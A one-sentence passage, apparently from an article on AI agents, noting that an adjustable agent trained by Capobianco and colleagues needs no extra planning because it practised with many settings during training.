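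The adjustable agent that Capobianco and colleagues trained does not need this extra planning, because it practised with many different settings during training.
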